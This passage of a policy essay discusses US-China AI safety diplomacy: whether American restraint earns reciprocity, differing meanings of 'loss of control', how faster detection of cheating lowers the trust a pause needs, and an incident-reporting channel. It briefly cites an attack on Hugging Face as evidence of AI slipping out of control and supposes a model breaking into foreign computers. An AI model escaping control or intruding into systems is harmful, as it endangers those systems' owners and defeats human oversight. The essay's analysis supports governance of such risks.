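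This argument weakens the hope that American restraint would bring Chinese restraint. If Beijing mainly fears American models, an American safety floor gives it much of what it wants, and it could welcome the floor and do nothing in return. That wouldn't make the floor a mistake, since it protects Americans too, but Washington shouldn't count on reciprocity.

The two sides may also mean different things by control. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that people in China define "loss of control" in many ways. An American safety researcher usually means a system that no longer obeys anyone, while a Chinese official could also mean a model that spreads forbidden political ideas. If negotiators never agreed on a definition, each government could keep the promise as it understood it and accuse the other of breaking it.

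How much this dispute matters depends on the kind of restriction. In the earlier accounting example, the testing law was worth adopting even if China ignored it, so a government that expects no restraint from Beijing can still adopt it. The six-month pause was worthwhile only if the government thought China was at least 41% likely to keep its word.

Better detection reduces the trust that a pause requires. If American officials would discover the cheating after two months and end the pause at once, they would lose a third as much, so they would need to think China only 19% likely to be honest to justify the pause. They don't have to decide in either case whether the Chinese government is trustworthy in general.

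Talks can also be useful to a government that expects to be deceived. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say safety talks could give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks honestly showing China what American researchers observe, and what they are doing about it, would be a powerful way to influence Beijing. She considers the attack on Hugging Face the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control of advanced AI could look like.

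The incident channel could provide a first test of good faith. If a Chinese model broke into foreign computers and Beijing sent a warning before anyone else noticed, Washington would have evidence of good faith that speeches cannot provide. But a channel can fail in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon said China's defence ministry had declined its request for a call.

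The test will work only if the governments define what they have to report. Christopher LaRoche, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If the criteria were vague and China reported nothing, officials in Washington also couldn't tell whether it had hidden an incident, had judged one too small to report or had none to report. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An agreed list of reportable incidents would give each country a way to catch the other breaking a promise, without slowing either country's research.
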